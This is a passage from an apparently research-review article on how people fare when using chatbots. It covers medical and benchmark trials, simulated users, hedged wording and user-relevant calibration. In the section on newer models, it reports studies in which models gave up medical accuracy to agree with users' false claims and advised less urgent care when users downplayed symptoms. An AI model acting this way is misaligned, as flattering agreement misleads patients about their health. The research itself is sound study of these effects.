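In ChatBench, most of this loss occurred before the model gave its answer, whereas in the medical trial at least as much occurred afterwards as before. The answer options probably account for some of the difference, because a ChatBench user who gets "559" from the model can find it among the four options, while a user in the medical trial who gets three possible diagnoses has to choose among them without a list of options to check against.

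### The case that people gain

Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed the ChatBench data and drew a more favourable conclusion. People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, the researchers estimate that access to Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy by 16 points and access to GPT-4o by 24. They estimate that users went from a wrong answer to a right one on 25% of questions with the weaker model and 29% with the stronger one. Switches from right to wrong were less common, at 12.3% and 8.6%. None of the 667 people in the data had an expected loss distinguishable from zero.

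Llama-3.1-8B was right only 39% of the time by the study's measure, less often than the people it was helping, so they would have done worse by copying its answers. Users also improved on questions that the model could not solve alone, by an estimated amount that would raise a 40% chance of being right to about 60%. In the fixed-advice data, by contrast, people lost accuracy on every item the AI got wrong.

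This finding depends on how the study decided which questions the model couldn't solve. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's own accuracy at 71% and found that its users did better. But on Chang and colleagues' free-text test, GPT-4o beat its users in every subject except moral reasoning. Riedl and Weidmann's lower figure for the model suggests that they used a stricter test, closer to the letter-only format. If so, the model may be able to solve some of the "unsolvable" questions when it can write out its reasoning, as it does in a chat.

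That can't be the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which users correctly answered questions that the model got right less than 10% of the time, even in free text. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, so the user's way of asking apparently helped. In the rest, users answered correctly without getting the right answer from the model, though some of these must have been lucky guesses, since there were four options.

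Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with the AI was only moderately correlated with skill at answering alone (0.34). Users whose messages took account of what the model did and didn't know got better replies, and the same user got better replies on the questions where she did this more. Language models rated the messages for this, and individual human raters agreed poorly with one another, so it isn't clear exactly what the ratings measure. A well-specified message may also get a better reply whether or not its author was thinking about what the model knows.

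### Why both results can hold

The two studies use different baselines. The gains of 16 and 24 points are relative to people with no help. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the control group had search engines and the health service's website, which is written for people in their position. The trial had no unaided group, so its participants may well have learned something from the chatbots, but no more than they could have learned from a search. In both studies, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o did alone, at least when it could answer in free text.

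The studies also differ in whether participants knew which information to give the model. ChatBench participants had the whole question in front of them, nearly all of it relevant, and could have copied it word for word. The medical participants also had the facts, but they lacked the medical knowledge to tell which ones mattered. Someone who doesn't know that a sudden onset is significant has no reason to mention it, and can't tell from a calm reply that anything is missing.

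*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also fits this explanation. It tested people without expertise on difficult biology benchmarks. Those with only internet access got about 5% right, while those who also had language models got over 17%, often close to or above the models' own scores. The control group could search here as well, so access to search doesn't always remove the benefit. But participants were given fully written questions, and few websites explain specialist biology to novices.

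In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students had spent years learning which findings to report and could judge whether a suggested diagnosis fitted. The trial was small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

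By this reasoning, the engineer should do fairly well with her coke question. She knows that the fuel and the unit matter, even if she forgets to type them. Whether she gains anything from the chatbot depends on whether she would otherwise have guessed or opened a handbook.

### Benchmark scores as surrogate endpoints

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the outcome they care about is slow or expensive to observe. They may use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the outcome, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. But a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. A large trial then found that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, increased deaths even though they suppressed the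 irregular heartbeats.

A benchmark score could likewise go along with user accuracy without a higher score making users more accurate. The correlation of 0.45 in ChatBench concerns which questions users get right. A developer needs to know what happens to users when one model replaces another, so the relevant data points are pairs of models. With enough pairs, one could fit

Δ*U* = α + β·Δ*S* + error

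where Δ*S* is the difference in benchmark score between the two models and Δ*U* is the difference in their users' accuracy. The slope β is the average pass-through, and α is the change in user accuracy to expect when the score stays the same.

The benchmark could still be useful with a low β. If β were reliably 0.36 and α were zero, a developer could predict that a five-point gain in the score would raise users' accuracy by 1.8 points. A large error term would be a bigger problem, because some updates would then raise the score while making users' beliefs less accurate.

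Nobody could estimate the error term from these two studies. ChatBench tests only two models, which differ much more than most successive versions of a product do. The medical trial tests three. When tested without users, GPT-4o beat Llama 3 by 16 points at choosing the level of care, but people using either model did not differ detectably from the control group.

Bean and colleagues tested whether medical exam scores predicted which scenarios users would get right. They collected 236 questions mentioning relevant conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. However, only six of the questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned the bleeding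 that causes the sudden headache. Scores based on so few questions are noisy, so the measured correlation would look weak even if the true one were moderate.

### Simulated users

Having a second language model play the user is cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial this way, with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. They told it to use lay language and act as though it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did, and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time.

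The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results were weakly related to human results for choosing the level of care and unrelated for naming conditions. A developer who relied on them would have overestimated how well people do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

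Chang and colleagues tried to improve on this by training a simulated user on real conversations about 60% of their questions. They tested it on the rest. The table gives the correlation between each method's results and the accuracy of real users on the held-back questions.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter-only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
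| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user, an earlier design | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted human results less well than the free-text test, which involves no user. It rarely made the mistakes people make, so it often scored 100% on questions where real users did not. Training helped a lot, but for Llama-3.1-8B the trained simulator was only slightly better than the free-text test (0.65 against 0.61). It had also been trained on data from people using the same two models, so the experiment didn't test whether it would work on a new model, which is how a developer would want to use it. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people in tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

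### The case for testing with people

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that the field should shift its attention from how well AI systems perform alone to how well people perform with them. They think that benchmarks steer development, so tests of solo performance encourage developers to build systems that replace people and to neglect abilities such as asking a good clarifying question. They would keep solo benchmarks for cheap screening, use simulated people while developers are refining a design, and test with real participants when a system is close to deployment. They think simulated people can't replace real participants because they probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the diversity of real users.

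Kulveit and colleagues accept that human studies are slower and more expensive, but the payments to participants are modest. Bean and colleagues paid £2.25 per person, or about £2,900 for the whole trial. Detecting the 2.75-point gain from the earlier example would take about 1,540 people answering nine questions each, if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Paying them at ChatBench's rates would cost less than $10,000.

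Time may be the more serious constraint. Bean and colleagues took nearly eight weeks to collect their data and published the results 16 months later. Kulveit and colleagues propose faster recruitment and standard test platforms, which would speed up the collection.

LMArena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer, has been cited as a precedent for cheap testing with crowds. It shows that many people will take part, but their votes measure preference rather than belief accuracy.

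### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The strongest model in either study, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. No published trial appears to have repeated their design with the leading models of 2026. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. These studies relied mainly on people's reports of their own views and use, along with checks of chatbots' output.

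Tests without human users suggest that newer models still don't ask enough. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models in consultations based on health records. GPT-4o failed to cover the patient's past medical history in 66% of cases, GPT-5 in 87% and GPT-5.5 in 93%, although the rate of repetitive questions fell from 10% to 1% in the newer models. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) examined 943 failed consultations by three models. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive. The stronger models failed less often, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for all three.

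Many tests would miss this problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that when a test feeds the patient's messages to the model from a fixed script, the model receives the decisive facts whether or not it asks for them. A model that never asks questions can then do as well as one that does.

Users can also mislead a model by playing down their symptoms. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reports that OpenAI's health chatbot was more likely to suggest less urgent care when users did so or said that friends or family had. People in the medical trial already tended to underestimate urgency, so such advice would reinforce their mistake. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that models abandoned medical accuracy to agree with a user's false claim 2.8 times as often in multi-turn conversations as in single-turn ones.

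This evidence concerns what the model asks and answers, and does not show whether people have become better at picking the right suggestion from a reply. Failure to pick it accounted for at least half of the loss in naming conditions. The biology and rheumatology experiments show that people can gain a lot from a model when the question is complete or the user is trained, but they do not establish how much a patient at home would gain.

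A larger trial could help settle this. Syfrah (2025), a website that publishes clinical-trial records, lists a completed study of 6,360 adults in China, led by Chenxi Liu of Huazhong University of Science and Technology. Each participant read one of 48 short medical cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of care. They answered again after consulting either a search engine or a version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, from around the start of 2025. The researchers also tested models on their own and 33 doctors on the same cases. The record, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

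Because everyone answered once without help, the data will show both how much people improve on their first answers and how chatbot users compare with search users. If both groups improve by similar amounts, the disagreement between the medical trial and ChatBench would mostly be due to the choice of control group. If chatbot users barely improve, the better explanation would be that people have difficulty knowing what to tell the model.

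## How the wording of an answer changes what readers believe

Readers often have only an answer's wording to help them judge how likely it is to be right. They don't see the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. SimpleQA's grading rules don't count hedges, so two models with the same score could hedge differently and leave their readers with quite different beliefs.

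### What readers can tell from a default answer

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. Each of the 301 participants, all living in the US, saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

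For the exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave to the letter it chose. For the trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". They picked questions on which this confidence varied widely. This made the set harder than usual, and the models got only 50% to 63% of it right.

The table below shows how well the models' and readers' confidence matched the facts. Calibration error is the expected calibration error described earlier, and lower is better. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect.

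| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error, readers of default answers | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, model's internal confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination, readers of default answers | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
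| Discrimination, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

The calibration gap is the difference between the first two rows. On the exam questions it was about 0.15, mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. On the trivia questions it was only 0.02. But readers were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Readers who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at this.

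Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models sound surer than their internal confidence warrants, though they tested neither. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable next words are ones that support it.

### Longer answers and better-matched wording

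In a second experiment, the models wrote each explanation in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The shortest versions had about nine words and contained only the phrase and the answer, while the long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. Readers were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more confidence, but also when the explanation was longer. They were no better at spotting errors in the long versions (discrimination was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest).

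The rows for "matched wording" estimate what would happen if the phrase reflected the model's internal confidence. Readers saw phrases chosen without regard to that confidence, and the researchers then kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match it. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for confidence above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher.

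By this estimate, matched wording would close 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2. On the trivia questions, readers' calibration error would fall below the model's own. The discrimination gap would shrink by 35% to 65%. These figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data they used for the estimate. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, matched wording closed a little over a third of each gap for GPT-3.5.

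The hedged versions differed in content as well as tone. In one case, GPT-3.5 was asked to explain why it was unsure of A, the correct answer, and ended by stating that the correct answer was D. But a third experiment, in which the models only reworded their default explanations, gave similar results.

Readers also answered the exam questions themselves, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. They scored 51% with GPT-3.5, which was right on 52% of the same questions, and 45% with PaLM 2, which was right on 47%. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped readers recognise doubtful answers, but they didn't know enough to improve on them.

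Whether readers' beliefs became more accurate depends on the measure. Someone who puts 40% instead of 80% on a wrong answer gets a better Brier score for it (0.16 instead of 0.64), even if she gives the same answer.

### Hedges when people can look things up

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on 404 online workers, who could use any resources they liked to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions each. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links to sources. These answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

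One group saw answers without hedges. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") agreed with the AI less often than those who saw only plain answers (74.8% against 80.9%) and were more accurate (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") had smaller effects, with 77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy, neither significantly different from the results for plain answers. The two hedged groups also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is fairly weak.

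If hedges merely lowered trust, people would reject right and wrong answers alike. An exploratory analysis looked at the two cases separately.

| | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
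| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

With a first-person hedge, people rejected 8.4 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 3.0 points more of the right ones than they did with no hedge. With an impersonal hedge, the increases were 15.2 and 11.7 points, so people mostly trusted the answers less, whether right or wrong. The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, so readers who became more selective must have used other information. After a first-person hedge, people used their own internet searches for 34% of their answers, compared with 23% when there was no hedge. The increase after an impersonal hedge was smaller and not statistically significant.

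People's reactions to individual hedges explain only a small part of the overall gain in accuracy. Within the first-person group, accuracy was 75.7% on hedged answers and 73.6% on unhedged ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the group's overall accuracy was nine percentage points higher than that of the group given plain answers. Perhaps seeing a few hedges made people warier of everything the AI told them. Eight questions are too few to show whether any such wariness would last.

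People without the AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, and the fastest. That reflects how inaccurate this AI was. Based on the figures in the table, its plain answers would have helped people only if more than about 75% of them had been correct.

Participants' comments suggest why the impersonal hedge might be weaker. Asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, people who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%), while those who saw first-person hedges more often blamed the AI's own limitations (20.7% against 7.4%). If readers think the evidence is unclear, they have less reason to look elsewhere. A few people gave other reasons for the hedge, such as "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong".

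The first-person hedge also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their intention to rely on it at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. A developer who chose the wording based on user satisfaction would probably drop the only version that significantly improved accuracy.

### Experiments with other results

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a later experiment that used eight medical questions from the same source, again with an AI that was right on half of them. It compared plain answers with three ways of displaying uncertainty, and 48 people saw each. The first shaded each word according to how low a probability the model had assigned it. The second was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The third showed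 one percentage for the whole answer.

None of the displays made people detectably more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% with plain answers, 64.8% with shaded words, 64.6% with the diagram and 61.7% with the single percentage. Shading words increased how often people agreed with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right (88.6% against 82.7%) or wrong (57.3% against 51.7%).

One likely reason is that a word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may split probability between "large" and "big" in a true sentence, and may assign nearly all of it to a false date. A reader who sees mostly unshaded text could reasonably, but wrongly, take it as a sign that the facts are correct.

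People who saw the diagram clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people with plain answers, and ran web searches for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their final answers. One wrote that they hadn't checked because "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". The diagram apparently satisfied people's wish to examine the answer without giving them any independent evidence about it.

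Accurate uncertainty displays might still help, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used ordinary estimates, which are often overconfident when the model is wrong. The displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be what mattered. Participants in this experiment were already fairly cautious, which left less room for a warning to help. With plain answers, they rejected about 48% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 33% in the 2024 experiment, and many said they checked because they knew that AI makes mistakes.

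Xu, Song and Lee (2025), in *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, had 156 people play Codenames, a game of guessing which words a clue refers to, with suggestions from an AI. When the AI expressed medium uncertainty, people performed better, trusted it more and were more satisfied than when it expressed high or low uncertainty, whether or not it was accurate. This supports medium uncertainty as a default tone, but if the same tone raises trust in both accurate and inaccurate AIs, it doesn't help people tell them apart.

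Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured beliefs more directly. Their 304 participants used a slider to rate how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, then read an AI response and rated the statement again. The response was hedged, plain or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), and gave little or much supporting detail.

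Plain responses moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 13.2 for emphatic responses and 10.6 for hedged ones. More facts, statistics and citations also made responses more persuasive. The AI was always right on the factual claims, although participants didn't know this, so hedging on those claims could only weaken a correction.

Even with an AI that was always right, participants ended up on the correct side of only 80.0% of the factual claims, up from 63.3% before they read its response. Some had misread it. Across both tasks, people misidentified which side the AI was on in 9.8% of cases, and when they did, they moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% when they understood it. Hedges seem to have made people discount what they had understood, and did not noticeably increase misreading.

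These studies are hard to combine because they use the word "medium" differently. Wu and colleagues used it for a plain statement with no hedge, while Steyvers and colleagues used it for "I am somewhat sure". Models usually produce plain statements unless a user or developer asks for something else, so their default style may be close to the most persuasive one.

### One phrase, several probabilities

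A hedge can also fail because the reader misinterprets it. Readers also disagree with one another more than the averages show. Steyvers and colleagues compared how pairs of readers responded to the nine styles of explanation and found an average correlation of about 0.55 for the exam questions and 0.34 for the trivia.

Models and people also use phrases such as "very likely" differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew on decades of psychological research to collect the probabilities people attach to 115 such phrases. They had GPT-4o answer science questions using these phrases, and calculated which probability for each phrase would best predict whether the answer was right.

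| Phrase | People's average reading | Best-fitting value for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The most striking values here are the least reliable. The value of zero for "likely" probably reflects a few wrong answers, and "can", "reasonable to assume" and "very likely" all have the same value, which suggests there was too little data to separate them. The values also come from one model on one set of questions.

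Duan and colleagues got a more robust result by taking the phrases at face value, as a human reader would. They tested two models on several sets of questions, and in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, the phrases predicted whether answers were right or wrong better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where discrimination was 0.41. This is below chance, so a reader would have done slightly better by treating its confident wording as a sign that the answer was wrong.

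Models can also misread the phrases people use to express uncertainty. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compared the probabilities that people and models assign to such phrases. Duan and colleagues cite its finding that prior knowledge biases these interpretations. A user who writes that something is "probably" true may therefore not convey the probability she has in mind.

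Models also express certainty differently across languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked models to answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. GPT-4o's wording reflected the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its answers contained a weak phrase such as "I think", while in German and Mandarin it mostly used strong ones.

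In one study, bilingual speakers of English and either French, German or Japanese (45 for each pair) saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. The Japanese-English bilinguals relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, presumably because Japanese speakers may hedge out of politeness or habit. They also relied more often on strongly worded replies in Japanese (79%, against 66% in English across all the bilingual groups).

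Rathi and colleagues multiplied these reliance rates by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong, and estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer at 11.7% in Japanese and 7.5% in English. These estimates are rough because the reliance rates came from trivia questions and the error rates from exam questions. Participants also didn't see the actual answers, which they might have found implausible. Still, a developer who tunes a model's hedges on English speakers cannot assume that translated hedges will have the same effect.

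Even within one language, people disagree about how strong a phrase is. Three annotators sorted GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong. Their agreement was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Numbers or words

A percentage would remove some of the ambiguity in a phrase like "I am not sure." Under the rule that Steyvers and colleagues used for GPT-3.5, that phrase covers both an answer with a 30% chance of being right and one with a 60% chance. In a choice between four options, a 60% chance is quite a strong recommendation, but readers can't tell that from the phrase.

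Kim and colleagues used words rather than numbers to express uncertainty in their 2024 experiment because earlier research had found that people prefer words and find them more intuitive, while even experts often misread numbers. Words also appear in the answer itself, where readers are unlikely to miss them.

The experimental results are mixed. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a single percentage became less confident in their own answers but no more accurate. Compared with plain answers, agreement was lower when the answer was right (76.6% against 82.7%) and slightly higher when it was wrong (55.1% against 51.7%), though neither difference was clearly more than chance. By contrast, Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment led by Gagan Bansal in which displaying an AI classifier's confidence improved people's performance.

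These experiments don't show that words work better than numbers in chatbot answers, because none of them gave one group a percentage and another the equivalent phrase for the same answers. They also differed in participants and year, and the percentage in the medical experiment was the model's own estimate, which was often too high when its answer was wrong. A reply could include both, as in "likely, about 70%", which would at least tell the reader what "likely" is supposed to mean.

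### Explanations and sources

Readers consider a hedge together with everything else in the reply. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. Participants looked for sources and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself.

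The researchers then tested these features on 308 people, who answered difficult questions with the help of an AI. The AI's answers were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Some included an explanation, some included clickable sources, some included both, and some included neither.

Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. In the formula for user accuracy, this raises *c* and lowers *r*, so explanations help only if the model is right often enough. Sources raised reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and lowered reliance on wrong ones.

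People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or there was none. If a new version of a model contradicts itself less but still makes some errors, readers may lose a clue that helped them spot those errors.

Explanations and sources also made people more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. A reply that looks complete may therefore discourage people from looking further, much as the diagram did, even though a follow-up question can reveal a mistake.

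Sources can help only if they are relevant and readers use them, and people overstate how often they use them. In the 2024 hedging experiment, participants reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked on a link for only 31% to 35%. Some of the difference may come from people who read only the titles. One participant said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

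### When hedging has raised accuracy

The clearest gain came from an AI that was wrong half the time, among people who could search the web and did quite well without any AI. Both conditions matter. Participants in the exam-question experiment, by contrast, recognised doubtful answers but had nothing better to replace them with. An engineer who reads "I'm not sure, but it's 28.0" can check a handbook, if she has one and the number matters enough to look up.

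The model's accuracy matters because a hedge on a right answer does harm. Suppose a model is right with probability *a* and hedges at random. With the first-person effects from the medical experiment, a hedge changes the reader's accuracy by

(1 − *a*) × 8.4 − *a* × 3.0 points

A first-person hedge added at random improves readers' accuracy on average only if the model is right less than about 74% of the time. For an impersonal hedge, which raises accuracy by 15.2 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 11.7 when the model is right, the limit is about 57%. If the model is right 90% of the time, a random first-person hedge lowers accuracy by about 2 points on each hedged answer, and an impersonal one by about 9. These limits are rough because the underlying estimates are exploratory and imprecise, but a disclaimer on every answer is likely to become more harmful as models improve.

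If a model hedges selectively, the effect on readers' accuracy depends on how often its hedged answers are right. On the same figures, a first-person hedge reduces mistakes overall when the answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal hedge does so when the chance is above about 43%. These thresholds assume that people respond to selective hedges as they did to random ones, and they give equal weight to believing a wrong answer and rejecting a right one.

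Readers respond so weakly to hedges that even placing them perfectly would not help much. If a model that is right 90% of the time put a first-person hedge on every wrong answer and on no right ones, its readers would gain 0.8 points in accuracy. They would still accept about half of the wrong answers. If they did as well on the questions the model got wrong as people who had no AI, the gain would be about 2 points.

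Participants in the medical experiment had little reason to respond more strongly to the hedges, since half of the hedged answers they saw were right. A stronger response would make sense if hedges fell mostly on wrong answers, but readers would first have to discover that the hedges were reliable. If a model hedges about everything, they learn instead that its hedges are unreliable.

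## What kind of calibration a user can act on

Confidence figures can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a user decide which answers to trust. Suppose Model A gives 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time. Model B gives 95% confidence for 70% of its answers and 45% for the other 30%, and it is right at exactly those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, and both are right 80% of the time overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.80).

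A user who is right 60% of the time on her own does best with Model A by adopting every answer, which makes her right 80% of the time. With Model B, she can adopt the answers given with 95% confidence and use her own judgement for the rest, which makes her right 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5% of the time. A leaderboard that showed only accuracy and calibration error would rank the two models equal.

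The Brier score, where lower is better, does separate them. For a calibrated model, an answer given with confidence *p* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*), so Model A scores 0.16 and Model B about 0.11. But a better Brier score doesn't guarantee a benefit either. A calibrated model that gave 90% on half its answers and 70% on the other half would score 0.15, slightly better than Model A. This user would gain nothing from the difference, because both figures are above her own 60% and she should adopt every answer from either model.

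Her gain from Model B also depends on her being right 60% of the time on the questions Model B is unsure about. If those questions are hard for her too, and she would get only 40% of them right, she should adopt Model B's answers even though only 45% of them are right, and her overall accuracy is back to 80%. A confidence figure's usefulness depends on what the user knows about the same questions, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

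### When a calibrated figure points the wrong way

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that the problem can be worse than this. They consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient. The user forms her own confidence that "yes" is right, then sees the model's. They argue that if a rational user would decide "yes" at some pair of confidence levels, she would also decide "yes" if either level were higher and nothing else changed.

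They prove that there are infinitely many situations where the model is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence is a sensible guide, but every decision policy that obeys this rule falls short of the best one. The proof starts from a small example in which the user and the model each have three levels of confidence. The table fills in this example, with each cell giving the chance that "yes" is right as either 20% or 80%. Six combinations of confidence levels occur, all equally often.

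| | Model states 40% | Model states 50% | Model states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's confidence is low | 20% | never occurs | never occurs |
| User's confidence is medium | 20% | 80% | never occurs |
| User's confidence is high | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The average of each column matches the model's stated figure, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The user's confidence is also sensible, since "yes" is right 20%, 50% and 60% of the time at her three levels. Either of them deciding alone would be right 60% of the time.

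The best policy is to decide "yes" in the three cells marked 80% and "no" in the others, which is right 80% of the time. But when the model states 50%, this policy requires the user to decide "yes" if her confidence is medium and "no" if it is high, which the rule doesn't allow. If she follows the rule, she can be right at most 70% of the time, by deciding "yes" whenever her confidence is high, and also when it is medium and the model states 50%.

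The model's 50% is correct on average across all the user's levels of confidence but wrong at each level, because it averages over cases that she could tell apart.

"Rational" has a narrow meaning here, because someone who had the table should use it to look up the right decision. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez argue that users don't have the table and are unlikely to discover a pattern that runs against common sense. They describe their examples as very stylised, although a single reversed pair of cells is enough to cause some loss.

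They propose a condition that rules out such reversals, which they call human-alignment. Write *h* for the user's confidence that "yes" is right and *b* for the model's. The two are perfectly aligned if

P(yes | *h*, *b*) ≤ P(yes | *h*′, *b*′) whenever *h* ≤ *h*′ and *b* ≤ *b*′

Alignment requires that "yes" never become less likely to be right when neither party becomes less confident in it. If alignment is perfect, some policy that obeys the rule is also the best possible. If alignment fails by at most a small amount α, and a right decision is worth one point and a wrong one nothing, the best policy that obeys the rule averages at most 2.5α points below the best possible. A violation of two percentage points therefore lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points.

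The condition depends only on the order of the figures, so a model could satisfy it even if every figure were ten points too high. The calibrated model in the table does not satisfy it.

One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, the model would then display 20% or 80%, depending on the user's confidence, and she would be right 80% of the time if she followed it. A chatbot that did this would have to find out what the user thought before giving its own figure.

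### Testing alignment with people

The 2023 paper also reanalysed 15,063 judgements that 471 Americans had made with AI advice on four tasks, such as naming the city in a photograph or spotting sarcasm. People with advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, the task closest to perfect alignment. This is weak evidence because there were only four tasks and they differed in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask readers to treat the result with caution.

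Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez then ran their own experiment, described in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile would be red or black. They then saw an AI's estimate, as a percentage, of the chance that the card would be red, and could change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design.

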